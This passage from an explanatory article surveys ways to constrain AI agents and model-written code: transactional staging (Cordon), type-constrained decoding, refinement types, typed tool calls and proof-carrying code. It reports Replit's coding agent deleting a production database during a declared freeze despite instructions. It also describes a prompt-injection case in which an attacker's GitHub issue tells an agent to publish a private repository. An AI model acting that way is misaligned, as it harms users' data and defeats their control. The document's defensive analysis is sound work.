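The test used 45 risky workflows in areas such as coding, office work and customer support. With no protection, the agent completed the forbidden action in all 45. Existing kinds of defence stopped 14 before commit, detected 5 only after the damage and missed 26, while Cordon stopped all 45.

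Chen and colleagues wrote the workflows themselves, combining nine types of defence with five types of risk that Cordon's rules address. They also wrote the versions of existing defences that they compared with Cordon. Every workflow contained a violation, so a system that blocked everything would also have scored 45. Cordon is unlikely to have earned its score that way, because agents running under it could still complete the tasks in two ordinary benchmarks. They completed 90.0% of a set of customer service tasks, against 87.5% without Cordon, and all of a set of command-line tasks with or without it. These results support the design, but they are weaker evidence that Cordon would catch every violation devised by someone else.

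Cordon also discards failed work more thoroughly than the tools programmers normally use. After Cordon discarded deliberately faulty steps, the agent could carry on correctly in all 15 trials. After a full reset and clean-up with Git, the standard tool for tracking versions of code, it could do so in 12 of 15, because Git does not restore all file permissions. When every workflow waited for a person's approval, the average task took 31 seconds instead of 26.

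The guarantee covers only actions that pass through Cordon and whose effects it can observe, and only the rules that someone has written.

### A deleted production database

One of Cordon's test cases is a clean-up command that deletes many files. The command stays inside the folder where the agent may work, so a rule about folders allows it. Cordon collects the deletions in the copy, counts them, and discards them because they exceed its limit.

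Something similar happened outside the laboratory in July 2025. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies, reported that Replit's coding agent had deleted his production database. He had declared a freeze and repeatedly told the agent to change nothing without permission. The agent wrote that the deletion was irreversible, but Lemkin restored the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from production ones.

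ACID alone would not have helped, since a database will carry out a mass deletion atomically and durably. The freeze was only an instruction in a prompt. Staging would have prevented the loss, because the agent would have worked on a copy and its changes would have reached the live data only after a check. A limit on deleted rows, or a rule against any changes during a freeze, would have made the deletion fail that check. A database account without permission to delete would also have prevented the loss, and is easier to set up.

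### When the validator relies on confidence

Cordon's validator applies stated rules, but *Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) uses the same vocabulary for a looser kind of check. Its system, ACID-Agent, answers questions about collections of data files. It works in cycles of exploring the data, running code and validating the result, and it keeps only the cycles that pass. The paper redefines each letter of ACID for agents. "Semantic consistency", for example, means that the outcome meets the task's objectives and constraints and fits the available evidence.

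ACID-Agent tests for this with three signals: whether the code ran without errors, whether a language model asked to reflect on the work finds fault with it, and how confident a model is in the output. The confidence in an output *y* of *n* tokens, given an input *x*, is

$$c(y \mid x) = \exp\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{i-1})\right)$$

which is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. For the parts of the code that matter most, ACID-Agent calculates this once with the evidence from the exploration in the input and once without it. If the evidence makes too little difference, the system treats the code as poorly grounded and tries again. The models that write the code don't reveal their token probabilities through their APIs, so a separate model with 0.6 billion parameters supplies them.

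For the refund, this would measure whether the order record makes an amount more probable. The record contains both the lamp's price of 40 euros and the order's total of 80, so it could raise confidence in either figure. The calculation never compares 30 + 80 with 80. A high score means that the small model assigns the output a high probability given the evidence, and people can't check that estimate the way they can check a sum.

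The method improves answers. On KramaBench, a set of 104 data analysis tasks, ACID-Agent scored 74.6% with the model Qwen3.5, against 64.0% for the same model in Anthropic's Claude Code. The 10.6% improvement in the paper's abstract is this difference in percentage points. With the stronger GLM-5.2, the gain was smaller, at 3.2 points (74.2% to 77.4%), and the cost per task rose from 12 to 61 cents.

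Part of ACID-Agent's gain comes from discarding failed attempts, as an ordinary database transaction does. When Sun and colleagues let failed attempts stay in the agent's files and memory, the score fell from 90.0% to 78.3%. They ran this comparison only on environmental data, the field where ACID-Agent had gained the most. Once an attempt has been marked as failed, discarding it requires no judgement about meaning. But ACID-Agent keeps any attempt that runs without errors and that the small model is confident in, even if it is wrong.

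## Type systems: rejecting ill-typed code as it is written

ACID-Agent takes a run without errors as a sign of good code, but one run covers only one set of data. A type checker's result holds for every run, but it uses very little information about the values. Suppose the shop asks a language model for a function that calculates refunds, and the model writes this in TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with types:

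```ts
function refundDue(price: number, quantity: number, orderTotal: number): number {
    return orderTotal;
}
```

The type checker accepts the function because it returns a number, as declared. But for one broken lamp, the function returns 80 euros instead of 40.

### What type soundness promises

Milner proved the classic guarantee in *A Theory of Type Polymorphism in Programming* (1978): well-typed programs, those the type system accepts, cannot "go wrong". In the small language he used, every program has a precise mathematical meaning, and a type violation, such as adding an integer to a truth value or calling an integer as a function, gives a program the special meaning "wrong". The blog post *Revisiting "well-typed programs cannot go wrong"* (2017) explains that "wrong" stands for a type error at run time, so a well-typed program can still return a wrong answer.

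Type checking doesn't prevent every crash either. A language's designers choose which errors its type system forbids, and ordinary type systems allow many common ones. Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026), in *Unreliable in Practice?*, collected faulty programs that seven language models had written in C, C++, Java and Rust. Of these, 34,057 compiled and then failed with an error while running, most often because they used a position outside the range of a list. Other errors don't cause a crash. When a calculation produces a number too large for its type, a Rust program built in debug mode stops, while C, C++ and Java programs usually continue with a wrong number.

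TypeScript guarantees less than Milner's language did. A programmer can give a value the type "any", which switches off most checks on it, so a TypeScript program can pass the checker and still fail with a type error.

Sound type systems also reject programs that would run without trouble. Milner's example is a function *F* that applies another function *f* to both halves of a pair:

$$F(f)(a, b) = (f(a), f(b))$$

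If *f* reverses lists, then *a* could be a list of numbers and *b* a list of words, and nothing would go wrong. Milner's checker rejects this call because it requires *a* and *b* to have the same type. It requires this because it has to accept or reject the definition of *F* without knowing which function a caller will supply, and some functions, such as square root, would fail on words. A more elaborate type system could accept this program, but according to the university course notes *Type Systems*, any sound type system will still reject some harmless programs.

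### Judging an unfinished program

A mask can block invalid tokens as a model writes JSON, but an ordinary type checker cannot do the same for tokens that cause type errors, because it works only on whole programs. If it ran after every token, it would report an error halfway through a function whatever the model had written, if only because a closing bracket was missing.

Constrained decoding needs to know whether some continuation would turn the text so far into a valid program. If *L* is the set of valid programs, the texts that pass this test form its prefix language:

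$$L^p = \{\, s \mid \text{there is a text } s' \text{ such that } s \text{ followed by } s' \text{ is in } L \,\}$$

A grammar is enough to decide this for JSON but not for typed code, because whether a name may appear at some point depends on how an earlier line declared it.

Mündler, He and colleagues (2025), in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, built an engine that makes this decision for a large part of TypeScript. In their example, a model is writing a function that tests whether a text is a whole number, and has got this far:

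```ts
function is_int(text: string): boolean {
    const num = Number(text);
    return !isNaN(num) && parseInt(num
```

The function parseInt turns text into a whole number, so its first argument must be a string, TypeScript's type for text. But *num* is already a number. The model might continue in several ways:

| Next text | Result | Grammar alone | Grammar and types |
|---|---|---|---|
| `;` | The statement ends inside an open bracket. | Blocks | Blocks |
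| `ber` | The name becomes "number", which no line declares. | Allows | Blocks |
| `()` | The program calls a number as a function. | Allows | Blocks |
| `, 10` | The first argument is a number, not a string. | Allows | Blocks |
| `.toString()` | The number becomes a string. | Allows | Allows |

Without the constraint, CodeLlama 34B wrote ", 10", and the program did not compile. With the constraint, it wrote ".toString()" and completed the function correctly.

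### The prefix automaton and the type search

The engine is an automaton in which every reachable state has some path to a finished program. Mündler and colleagues call this a prefix automaton. If it can read the text so far, a valid completion exists, whereas an ordinary automaton may already have entered a dead end.

To maintain this property, each state records the position in the grammar, the names declared so far with their types, the return type of the surrounding function, and the type required at the current point. For example, after "parseInt(num", the state records that the current expression is a number and that the argument must be a string.

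The engine then has to determine whether any continuation leads from one to the other. It first works out which types the unfinished expression could have with no further operations. If the program has declared *x* as a number and *xy* as a string, an expression that so far consists of "x" could turn out to be either. From each of these types, the engine searches a graph in which the nodes are types and the edges are operations:

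$$\text{number} \;\xrightarrow{\;.\text{toString}\;}\; \text{function returning a string} \;\xrightarrow{\;\text{call}\;}\; \text{string}$$

The search starts at "number", follows each permitted operation to the type it produces, and skips types it has already visited. Here it reaches "string" in two steps, so the engine allows ".toString". The engine blocks the comma in ", 10" because a comma would end the argument while its type is still "number".

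Such a search might never end. In TypeScript, every function has a member called valueOf, which is a function that returns the original one, so the search could keep producing more complicated function types. The engine therefore stops exploring types that are much more complex than the starting and goal types. This can make it reject valid code, but never makes it accept a chain of operations that breaks the typing rules.

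The same tracking applies to whole statements. In one test, DeepSeek Coder 33B wrote a loop to find a number's largest divisor but no return statement for the case where the loop finds nothing. The engine prevented the function from ending there, and the model added "return 1".

When Mündler and colleagues checked every token in the vocabulary this way, every problem ran past the five-minute limit. Their engine instead checks only the token the model draws, and has the model draw again if the check fails. With the smallest model, the first draw passed 99.4% of the time. Generation took 39% longer on one benchmark and 52% longer on the other.

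### Fewer compile errors, almost as many wrong programs

The benchmarks were TypeScript versions of HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short programming problems with tests. Six open-weight models with 2 to 34 billion parameters wrote functions from descriptions, translated them from Python, and repaired programs that did not compile. On average, 94% of the compile errors were type errors and 6% were syntax errors, so a grammar could have prevented few of them. The type constraint removed more than half of the compile errors when the models wrote or translated functions.

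The share of programs that passed their tests rose much less, by 3.5% to 5.5% in relative terms. For Qwen2.5 32B writing HumanEval functions, it went from 79.6% to 81.8%. The published figures also show why the gain was so small. Each model made 1,020 attempts at writing a function from a description. The counts below come from those figures, and the failure totals are approximate:

| Model | Failed the tests without the constraint | Of these, did not compile | Compiled with the constraint | Then passed the tests |
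|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 680 | 170 | 99 | about 15 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 307 | 35 | 26 | 17 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 221 | 36 | 21 | 15 |

Most of Qwen's failing programs already compiled, so removing compile errors could not fix them. When the constraint did make a Qwen program compile, the program was usually correct. Gemma 2 2B made many more type errors, but only about one in seven of its newly compiling programs were correct. A model that misuses types that often has probably also chosen a wrong method for the problem.

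Repair gave a larger gain because every program in that test initially failed to compile. The constraint raised the share of correct repairs by a relative 37% on average. Gemma 2 2B went from 12.1% to 22.6% on the MBPP problems, and Qwen2.5 32B from 48.0% to 54.0%.

Some compile errors remained because the guarantee applies only to programs the model finishes. CodeLlama once tried to sort a number, which TypeScript doesn't allow. The engine steered it to ".toString", and the model kept adding text operations until it reached the limit.

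### When the constraint rejects good code

These results depend on how Mündler and colleagues handled the gaps in their engine. It has about 11,000 lines of code, compared with 427,000 for the official TypeScript compiler, and it doesn't support features such as user-defined types. To imitate an engine without gaps, they kept every unconstrained program that compiled and used the constraint only to regenerate the ones that didn't. Part of the gain may therefore come from the second attempt, which the unconstrained models didn't get.

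Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, tested the same engine and six models but applied the constraint to every program. The result reversed, with unconstrained models passing more tests in nearly every setting. In the two exceptions, the difference was not significant. At the lowest temperature, Qwen2.5 32B solved 82.3% of the HumanEval problems without the constraint and 72.3% with it.

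The engine would have blocked 982 of the 4,231 programs that Gemma 2 2B wrote without the constraint and that compiled. One of them called isPalindrome before defining it. TypeScript allows this, but the engine doesn't, because the name is still undeclared at that point. With the constraint on, once the model had written "is", the engine let it complete only names that already existed, and it produced isNaN, an unrelated test. The resulting program compiled but gave wrong answers. In other runs, the same substitution sent the model into a loop.

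Training Qwen to avoid the unsupported features raised its constrained score to 77.6%, still below the 82.0% that the retrained model reached without the constraint.

Biagiola and colleagues tested a constraint without such gaps by enforcing the full grammar of TOML, a simple format for configuration files. The share of files that exactly matched the reference rose from 31.3% to 48.1% for Gemma 2 2B and from 40.3% to 41.3% for Qwen2.5 32B. It stayed at 62.5% for the newer Qwen3-Coder-Next, which has 80 billion parameters, because that model already made almost no syntax errors. They then removed the optional space before an equals sign from the grammar. Every TOML file can be written without that space, yet Qwen3-Coder-Next's score fell to 1.9%, and nearly all its attempts ran out of time or tokens.

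This agrees with Nguyen and colleagues' theorem that a mask cannot make the right answer less probable as long as it permits that answer. This guarantee no longer holds if an engine forbids the usual way of writing the right answer, even if another way remains. Developers who want type constraints for a large programming language should therefore run the real compiler first and constrain only a second attempt, as Mündler and colleagues did in their test.

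### Writing the typing derivation together with the code

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TyFlow*, object to masking even when the engine has no gaps. A mask removes ill-typed programs, but the model learns nothing about types from it, so it gets no better at choosing among the well-typed ones. In their example, CodeT5, a small model, had to write a Java function that returns the first odd number in a list. The correct line returns a list element, which is an `Integer` object, but the function's return type is `int`. Java converts one to the other automatically. CodeT5 gave this line a low probability, possibly because it hadn't learned this rule. With a type constraint, it wrote a different program that compiled but was still wrong.

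In TyFlow, the model doesn't write the program as text. It builds a typing derivation, the tree of rule applications that proves that a program has a certain type. The rule for calling a function is

$$\frac{\Gamma \vdash p_1 : t_1 \to t_2 \qquad \Gamma \vdash p_2 : t_1}{\Gamma \vdash p_1\,p_2 : t_2}$$

Here Γ is the list of declared names with their types. If $p_1$ is a function from type $t_1$ to type $t_2$, and $p_2$ has type $t_1$, then calling $p_1$ on $p_2$ gives a value of type $t_2$. A type checker applies the rule to a call that already exists. TyFlow applies it in reverse, while $p_1$ and $p_2$ are still unknown. Suppose the task is to write a function that returns its true-or-false input unchanged, and to call it on "true":

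1. The model selects the rule for calls. The program is now a call with two gaps, one for the function and one for its argument.
2. For the function, the model selects the rule for function definitions, which introduces an input *x* and leaves a gap for the body.
3. For the body, the model selects the rule for variables and fills in *x*, which it declares as a truth value.
4. The argument must now be a truth value too, and the model fills in "true".

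The finished derivation contains the program, which software can extract. At each step, TyFlow rejects any rule that doesn't fit the current gap. It also adds the gap's required type to the model's input, so the model doesn't have to work it out from distant lines.

Huang and colleagues trained two small models this way and compared them with the same models trained on ordinary text. They tested the models on Java and on SuFu, a research language with an unusual type system and few existing programs.

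| Language and base model | Correct at first attempt, text | Correct at first attempt, TyFlow | Did not compile, text | Did not compile, TyFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SuFu, CodeT5 (220 million parameters) | 24.1% | 37.9% | 83.1% | 0% |
| SuFu, T5Gemma2 (2 billion) | 29.3% | 43.1% | 61.2% | 0% |
| Java, CodeT5 | 10.4% | 11.9% | 38.5% | 3.5% |
| Java, T5Gemma2 | 17.9% | 23.2% | 15.2% | 3.1% |

Each language had only about 60 test problems, so CodeT5's gain in Java amounts to a single problem. The SuFu gain is larger, but it doesn't clearly show that the model learned the type system. When Huang and colleagues switched off all of TyFlow's checks, the CodeT5 version scored 24.1%, the same as the text version, and 74% of its programs did not compile. The improvement in first attempts appeared only when the software rejected invalid steps.

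Still, rejection worked better on derivations than on text. Discarding CodeT5's text programs until one compiled raised its SuFu score to 31.0%, compared with 37.9% for TyFlow. Some of that difference may come from an extra round of training that familiarized the TyFlow models with the new notation. TyFlow also requires someone to write out the language's typing rules and retrain the model, so a developer who uses a closed model through an API can't adopt it.

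### Newer models and compiler messages

Stronger models make far fewer type errors, at least in common languages. Nogueira and colleagues had models solve the same 1,651 contest problems in C++ and counted 2,486 compile errors from Qwen2.5 14B, 347 from GPT-4.1-mini and 102 from GPT-oss 120B, the newest model in the study. Of those 102 errors, 30 were type mismatches. Across all seven models, type mismatches made up 43% of compile errors in both Java and Rust. The study doesn't include the leading models of late 2026, which probably make fewer still.

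Rare languages and languages with strict type systems are harder for models. Mündler and colleagues cite tests in which 18% of o1-mini's Rust programs and 39% of DeepSeek R1's did not compile. In those tests, every model had error rates of 40% to 60% in OCaml and Haskell. Newer models have replaced these too, but they also have fewer examples of such languages to learn from than of common ones.

A coding agent can also fix type errors after writing the code, by compiling it, reading the error messages and making edits. This has several advantages over constrained decoding. The real compiler accepts everything the language allows, including a call to a function defined further down. The agent can change an early line when a later one reveals a mistake in it, which constrained decoding can't do once the tokens are written. Compiling and editing also works with closed models, whose APIs don't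 provide the full token probabilities that a type constraint needs.

Nogueira and colleagues tested a simple version of this, giving models up to two chances to correct a program after seeing the errors. The outcome depended on the kind of error:

| Error | Still there | Gone, but the program fails its tests | Program passes all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type mismatch | 33.7% | 58.5% | 7.8% |
| Missing import | 19.6% | 68.0% | 12.4% |

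A missing import needs one new line, whereas a type mismatch may involve several parts of the program. The models tested were mostly small or older ones without tools, so a current agent that can compile repeatedly should remove many more of the errors. Small models may still benefit from combining compiler feedback with type constraints. In Mündler and colleagues' repair test, adding the type constraint to the compiler's message resolved 53.7% more compile errors than the message alone.

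Neither study compares type-constrained decoding with a current agent that can run a compiler. But the gain from constraints shrank as models improved, even with the complete TOML grammar, and an incomplete engine made results worse. For a strong model writing a common language, running the compiler afterwards is probably enough. Constrained decoding remains most promising for small models and for new languages simple enough for an engine to cover completely.

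Neither method would correct the refund function. The declared type requires only a number, and both 40 and 80 are numbers, so the function compiles. An agent would get no error message to act on, and a type constraint would allow every token.

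## Refinement types: attaching conditions to values

A refinement type narrows an ordinary type with a predicate, so it can separate 40 from 80 where the type "number" can't. For the shop's refund, the type could be

$$\{\, v : \text{Int} \mid 0 < v \le \text{total} - \text{refunded} \,\}$$

This is the set of whole numbers *v* that are above 0 and no larger than what remains to be refunded. On order 1043 the limit is 50 euros, so the type rejects 80 but accepts both 40 and 50, and only 40 is right. The shop can tighten the type by requiring that *v* equal the price of the damaged item:

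| Amount | Above 0 and at most what is left | Equal to the damaged item's price |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | Rejects | Rejects |
| 50 | Accepts | Rejects |
| 40 | Accepts | Accepts |

The shop should keep the upper limit too, because an item can cost more than the order has left to refund.

The tighter type depends on which item the model recorded as damaged. Suppose another order contains a 40-euro lamp and a 25-euro shade. If the lamp arrived broken but the model records the shade, the type accepts 25 euros and rejects the correct 40.

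Types that mention other values, such as an order's total, are called dependent types. In languages such as Lean and Rocq, they can express almost any mathematical statement, but someone has to write the proofs. Refinement types usually limit what a type can express so that software can find the proofs.

### How the checker decides

*Gradual Liquid Type Inference* describes the check in three steps, which work like this:

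1. Wherever the program uses a value, the checker compares the type that the value has, with predicate *p*, to the type required there, with predicate *q*.
2. It turns the comparison into an implication. If *F* stands for everything known at that point in the program, then $F \wedge p \Rightarrow q$ must hold for all possible values.
3. An SMT solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula can be true, searches for values that make *F* and *p* true and *q* false. If there are none, the checker allows the use. If the solver finds some, they are a counterexample.

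Suppose the shop's function for sending money, `pay`, requires an amount of the first refined type. If the program passes it an amount straight from the model's record, the checker knows only that the amount is a whole number. The solver finds a whole number that breaks the condition, such as 0, and the checker rejects the program. Adding a test solves the problem:

```haskell
if 0 < amount && amount <= total - refunded
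    then pay total refunded amount
    else passToStaff
```

Inside the "then" branch, *F* includes the condition that the program has just tested, so the implication holds.

### A proof that fails

A developer might prefer to cap the refund at whatever is left, paying min(requested, total − refunded). In LiquidHaskell, which adds refinement types to the programming language Haskell, the function looks like this:

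```haskell
{-@ refundDue :: requested:{v:Int | 0 < v}
              -> total:Int
              -> refunded:{v:Int | 0 <= v && v <= total}
              -> {v:Int | 0 < v && v <= total - refunded} @-}
refundDue :: Int -> Int -> Int -> Int
refundDue requested total refunded =
    if requested <= total - refunded
        then requested
        else total - refunded
```

The first four lines state the refined types of the three inputs and the result. The "then" branch passes because the requested amount is above 0 and the program has just tested that it is within the limit. In the "else" branch, the checker has to prove that total − refunded is above 0. It can assume only that the earlier refunds don't exceed the total, and they could equal it. The solver finds the counterexample total = refunded = 80, where the function would return 0 for a request of 40 euros.

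The developer can require that some money be left on the order, and every caller then has to establish that before calling the function. Alternatively, the function can pass fully refunded orders to staff. Allowing a result of 0 would also satisfy the checker, but the shop would then send payments of 0.

Even the corrected function can issue a wrong refund that satisfies the type. If the model requests 80 euros on order 1043, the function caps the refund at 50 and pays it. A plain test would have rejected the 80 and exposed the mistake.

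### From ML to liquid types

Freeman and Pfenning introduced refinement types in 1991 for the programming language ML. Clancy's *Refinement Types, Annotated Bibliography* describes the problem they wanted to solve. A programmer may know that a list can't be empty at a certain point in the program and handle only the non-empty case, but the compiler still reports a missing case. Freeman and Pfenning let the programmer divide a type into named subsets, such as empty and non-empty lists, and the type checker tracked which subset a value belonged to.

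Later systems added conditions on numbers, but programmers had to write many of them by hand. *Liquid Types* (Rondon, Kawaguchi and Jhala, 2008) automated much of this work. Its tool takes a program and a short list of candidate conditions, such as "at least 0" or "less than the list's length". For each value, it finds the combination of candidates that it can prove. The tool reduced the annotations needed to prove that programs never read outside an array from 31% of the program text to under 1%.

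This works only if the solver can settle each implication. Montenegro, Nieva and colleagues explain in *Extending Liquid Types to Arrays* that liquid types exclude quantifiers such as "for every" to keep the logic decidable, meaning that some procedure always ends with a yes or no. Adding and comparing whole numbers is decidable, but multiplying two unknown whole numbers is not, so a rule such as "the amount equals the quantity times the price" can leave the solver without an answer. If the price is fixed at 40, the rule only multiplies by a constant and is decidable again.

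The solver is also part of the trusted base, everything that must be correct for the guarantee to hold. *Mechanizing Refinement Types (extended)* (2022) gives a computer-checked proof that a refinement type system is sound, but the proof assumes that the implication checker meets certain requirements. The paper leaves verifying real solvers to future work.

The solver's numbers can also differ from the computer's. LiquidHaskell treats Haskell's `Int` as unlimited whole numbers and `Double` as exact real numbers, according to *To Zip Through the Cost Analysis of Probabilistic Programs* (2025). On a computer, an `Int` has a maximum, and a `Double` is rounded, so 0.1 + 0.2 does not exactly equal 0.3. The shop should store amounts as whole cents and set a maximum well below the limit of `Int`.

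### Proving a condition once or testing it every time

A run-time test gives the same guarantee as a static proof, but only for the value it checks rather than for every input. When the model writes only a refund record, the test is enough. The amount isn't known until the model writes it, so no proof could replace the test. The test also takes little compute, and if the record fails, no money has left the shop.

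Static checking still helps with the program around the model. It can establish that every path to `pay` includes the test, even paths a developer adds next year. Proofs become more useful when the model writes code. A function that calculates refunds may run thousands of times on orders nobody tried during testing, and `refundDue`, for example, fails only when nothing is left to refund. If the model writes a program with several actions, checking it before it runs also keeps it from stopping halfway, after some actions have taken effect.

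Developers can add run-time tests without changing a language's type system. *FLAT* (2025) describes doing this in Python, where a developer annotates functions with conditions and a tool transforms the program to check those conditions at run time.

Neither method checks that the inputs are current, so the shop still needs a database transaction that protects both the test and the write.

### Language models that write refined code

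Language models can write many of the annotations that used to take experts days or weeks. In *Neurosymbolic Modular Refinement Type Inference*, Sakkas, Sahu and colleagues (2025) built an agent that proposes refinement types for every function in a Haskell package and uses LiquidHaskell to check them. They tested it on three packages with conditions ranging from the structure of data to memory safety. Using a model of only 3 billion parameters fine-tuned for the task, the agent generated types for up to 94% of the functions in a few hours.

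Models have also become much better at writing the programs themselves. F\* is a language that combines refinement and dependent types and uses an SMT solver to do much of the proving. *Towards Neural Synthesis for SMT-Assisted Proof-Oriented Programming* (2024) collected about 32,000 F\* definitions and had models write each one from its type. Small fine-tuned models did about as well as GPT-4.

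Two years later, in *Formalizing Data Structures and Algorithms with Agents*, Swamy (2026) had agents using Claude Opus 4.6 implement algorithms from a standard textbook in F\* and Pulse, its extension for programs that change memory. Swamy gave instructions only in English and wrote none of the code, specifications or proofs. In about a month, the agents produced more than 100,000 lines covering some 50 algorithms and data structures. F\*'s *Agentic Proof-Oriented Programming* reports two further projects of more than 100,000 lines each: a garbage collector (which reclaims unused memory) for the language OCaml, and an implementation of TLS 1.3, the protocol that secures web connections.

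The proofs cover only what the types state. Swamy's catalogue, which an AI review compiled, includes Kruskal's algorithm, which should find the set of edges with the lowest total weight that connects a graph. The only condition listed is that the result is a forest, a set of edges without cycles. A program that always returned no edges would meet that condition. Pulse also didn't check at first that loops end, and a function that never returns satisfies any condition on its result. A colleague added a termination check, and the agents then used it for nearly all the loops.

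People still contribute to the proofs. *Proofs Promptly* (Ioannidis, Swamy and colleagues, 2026) describes a division of labour in which the expert supplies a key invariant, a condition that stays true throughout a computation. Proofs cost much more when no solver handles the routine steps. In *Are we formal proofs yet?*, Spiwack (2026) had an agent write a small program in Rocq and roughly estimated that the proofs cost a hundred times as much to generate as the code.

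A refinement type could also guide a model while it writes. *SYSERTSKITE* (2024) proposes a type checker that uses an SMT solver to check the conditions and removes tokens that could never lead to correct code. This would have the same weakness as a schema mask. Suppose the limit is 50 euros and a model starts to write 80, one digit at a time. The mask has to allow the "8", because 8 euros is within the limit. It then blocks the "0", and the customer receives 8 euros. Testing the finished amount would have rejected 80 and let the model try again.

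### Conditions on tool calls

When an agent writes a short program that calls several tools, a checker can examine the whole program before any of it runs. Fonseca's *AeonBox* proposes this as an alternative to asking people for permission, citing Anthropic's figure that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts.

AeonBox gives each tool a refinement type. In its main example, an agent can read code repositories on GitHub, some of them private, and post public issues. Its session starts clean and becomes tainted when the agent reads a private repository. The function that posts a public issue accepts only a clean session. The types also require the program to use each session value exactly once, so it can't keep an old clean session for later.

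Suppose an attacker writes an issue with instructions to publish the largest private repository. If the agent reads the issue and obeys, it writes a program that reads the repository and then posts an issue. That program fails the type check, so none of it runs. Cordon has a similar rule against sending secrets to unauthorised places, but it lets the agent work first and checks the collected effects before releasing them.

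Fonseca gives a design and examples but no measurements. The tools are Python functions, so the guarantee depends on their declared types being right. The rule also blocks harmless work. Once a session has read a private repository, it can't post any public issue, even one that contains nothing private.

*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) proves more generally that adding agent calls to an ordinary typed language preserves every guarantee of its type system. Each call declares the type of result it needs and how many levels of further agents it may start. The model responds with a program in the same language, which may contain more agent calls within that limit. The caller also has to handle getting no result, since the model may fail to produce a usable program. The proof replaces each agent call with the program that the model supplied, which leaves an ordinary typed program. The guarantees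 therefore hold regardless of how good the model is, but they cover only the properties that the types express.

In *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills*, Metere (2026) applies refinement types to agent skills, packages of instructions and scripts that extend what an agent can do. Each skill declares the capabilities it needs, such as reading files or contacting the internet, and the type system rejects any tool call that needs an undeclared one. Metere treats the model as an opponent that might request anything, and does not try to verify it. The method proves that a skill uses only its declared capabilities, but it does not check what the skill does with them, so a skill with permission to issue refunds would pass whether it refunded 40 euros or 80.

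The refund amount needs a richer condition, because it must match a price that an earlier tool call returned. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) cites this kind of link as a reason for using Lean's dependent types. Simpler logics that treat each step as a true-or-false statement can't describe the nested arguments of a tool call or compare values from different steps.

### What programmers find hard

Few programmers use refinement types, although versions exist for Haskell, Java, Rust and other languages. *Usability Barriers for Liquid Types* (Gamboa, Reese and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 developers, 12 new to LiquidHaskell and 7 experienced with it, and identified nine barriers, from installation to proof techniques. One new user with a doctorate in theorem proving couldn't install the tool.

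Choosing the conditions was hard even for skilled programmers. In a pilot, participants spent more than 30 minutes trying to find one complex condition, and the researchers dropped the exercise. In the main study, participants often wrote conditions that were true but too weak. For a function that removes one element from a queue, one participant required only that the queue become shorter, not that it shrink by exactly one. Another participant realised that a check may pass only because the condition is too permissive, although a failed check always means that something needs fixing.

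A check can also pass because the assumptions contradict each other, since anything follows from a contradiction. An experienced user once added a definition that made every property in the program pass, then found that it had introduced an impossible assumption. If the shop's code assumed both that refunds never exceed the total and that they always do, the checker would accept a refund of any size. Developers can test for this by confirming that the checker rejects a false statement, such as 80 ≤ 50.

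When a proof fails, the programmer doesn't always get the solver's counterexample in a useful form. One participant complained of messages like "5 is not less than 4", which didn't explain what was wrong in the program. In *Refinement Type Refutations*, Webbers, von Gleissenthall and Jhala propose explanations that follow the structure of the program instead. Checking can also be slow, and one developer recalled a full proof that took about five hours.

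The study was small and used an older version of LiquidHaskell, and its participants worked without AI agents. Agents can now do much of the annotation, proof and repair work, but they can write conditions that are too weak, as with Kruskal's algorithm.

*Refinement-Types Driven Development* (2025) advises developers to start with the functions where a condition brings the most benefit for the least effort, and to add more conditions as the program grows. The shop would start with `pay`, because every refund goes through it and its condition fits on one line.

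## Proof-carrying code: making the untrusted side supply the proof

A refinement type checker searches for proofs itself, so the shop has to run a large SMT solver and trust its answers. With proof-carrying code, whoever supplies a program also supplies a proof that it obeys the recipient's rules, and the recipient only checks the proof. The recipient doesn't have to trust the supplier, so the supplier can be a language model.

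### Necula's scheme

George Necula and Peter Lee presented the idea in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (1996), and Necula worked out the theory in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997). They tried it on packet filters, small programs that pick out the network packets an application needs. A filter runs fastest inside the core of the operating system, where a faulty one could overwrite any data in memory. The scheme has four steps:

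1. The recipient publishes a safety policy. Here, a filter could read the packet and a small work area, write only to the work area, and jump only forwards in its code, so it could never loop forever.
2. A generator goes through the machine code and builds a logical formula. Each instruction that reads or writes memory adds a condition. If the formula is true, the code obeys the policy.
3. The producer proves the formula and sends the proof along with the code.
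4. The recipient generates the formula again from the code it has received, and a small proof checker verifies that the proof establishes it. If so, the code can run without further checks.

Suppose a filter reads the byte at position 40, counting from 0, and every packet has at least 64 bytes. The generator produces the condition

$$\text{length} \ge 64 \;\Rightarrow\; 0 \le 40 < \text{length}$$

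which takes one line to prove. If the filter read position 100 instead, the condition would fail for a packet of 64 bytes, so no proof would exist. The producer would have to add a test of the packet's length before the read, just as the shop had to test the amount before calling `pay`.

The producer can't substitute an easier formula, because the recipient generates it. If someone alters the code in transit, either the proof no longer fits or the altered code is still safe. A digital signature, by contrast, shows who sent the code but not what it does.

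Necula and Lee wrote four packet filters in assembly language. Each took up about a kilobyte or less, including its proof. Checking a proof, which the recipient does only once, took 1 to 3 milliseconds. The filters ran faster than versions made with three established techniques because they needed no safety checks while running. The proof covers only the safety policy, though, so a filter that picks out the wrong packets could still pass.

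### Finding a proof and checking one

A formal proof spells out every step, and each step follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, gives a small example with two statements, *x* and *y*, and four conditions that cannot all hold:

| Line | Content | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | *x* or *y* | Given |
| 2 | *x* or not *y* | Given |
| 3 | not *x* or *y* | Given |
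| 4 | not *x* or not *y* | Given |
| 5 | *x* | If *x* were false, line 1 would make *y* true, and line 2 would fail. |
| 6 | Contradiction | Line 5 makes *x* true, line 3 then makes *y* true, and line 4 fails. |

The proof lists, in order, the lines that each step uses, so the checker only has to look them up. With two statements, one could try all four combinations of true and false. With 300 statements, there are more combinations than atoms in the observable universe, and a solver may search for a very long time before it finds a proof. The checker's work, however, depends mainly on the length of the proof.

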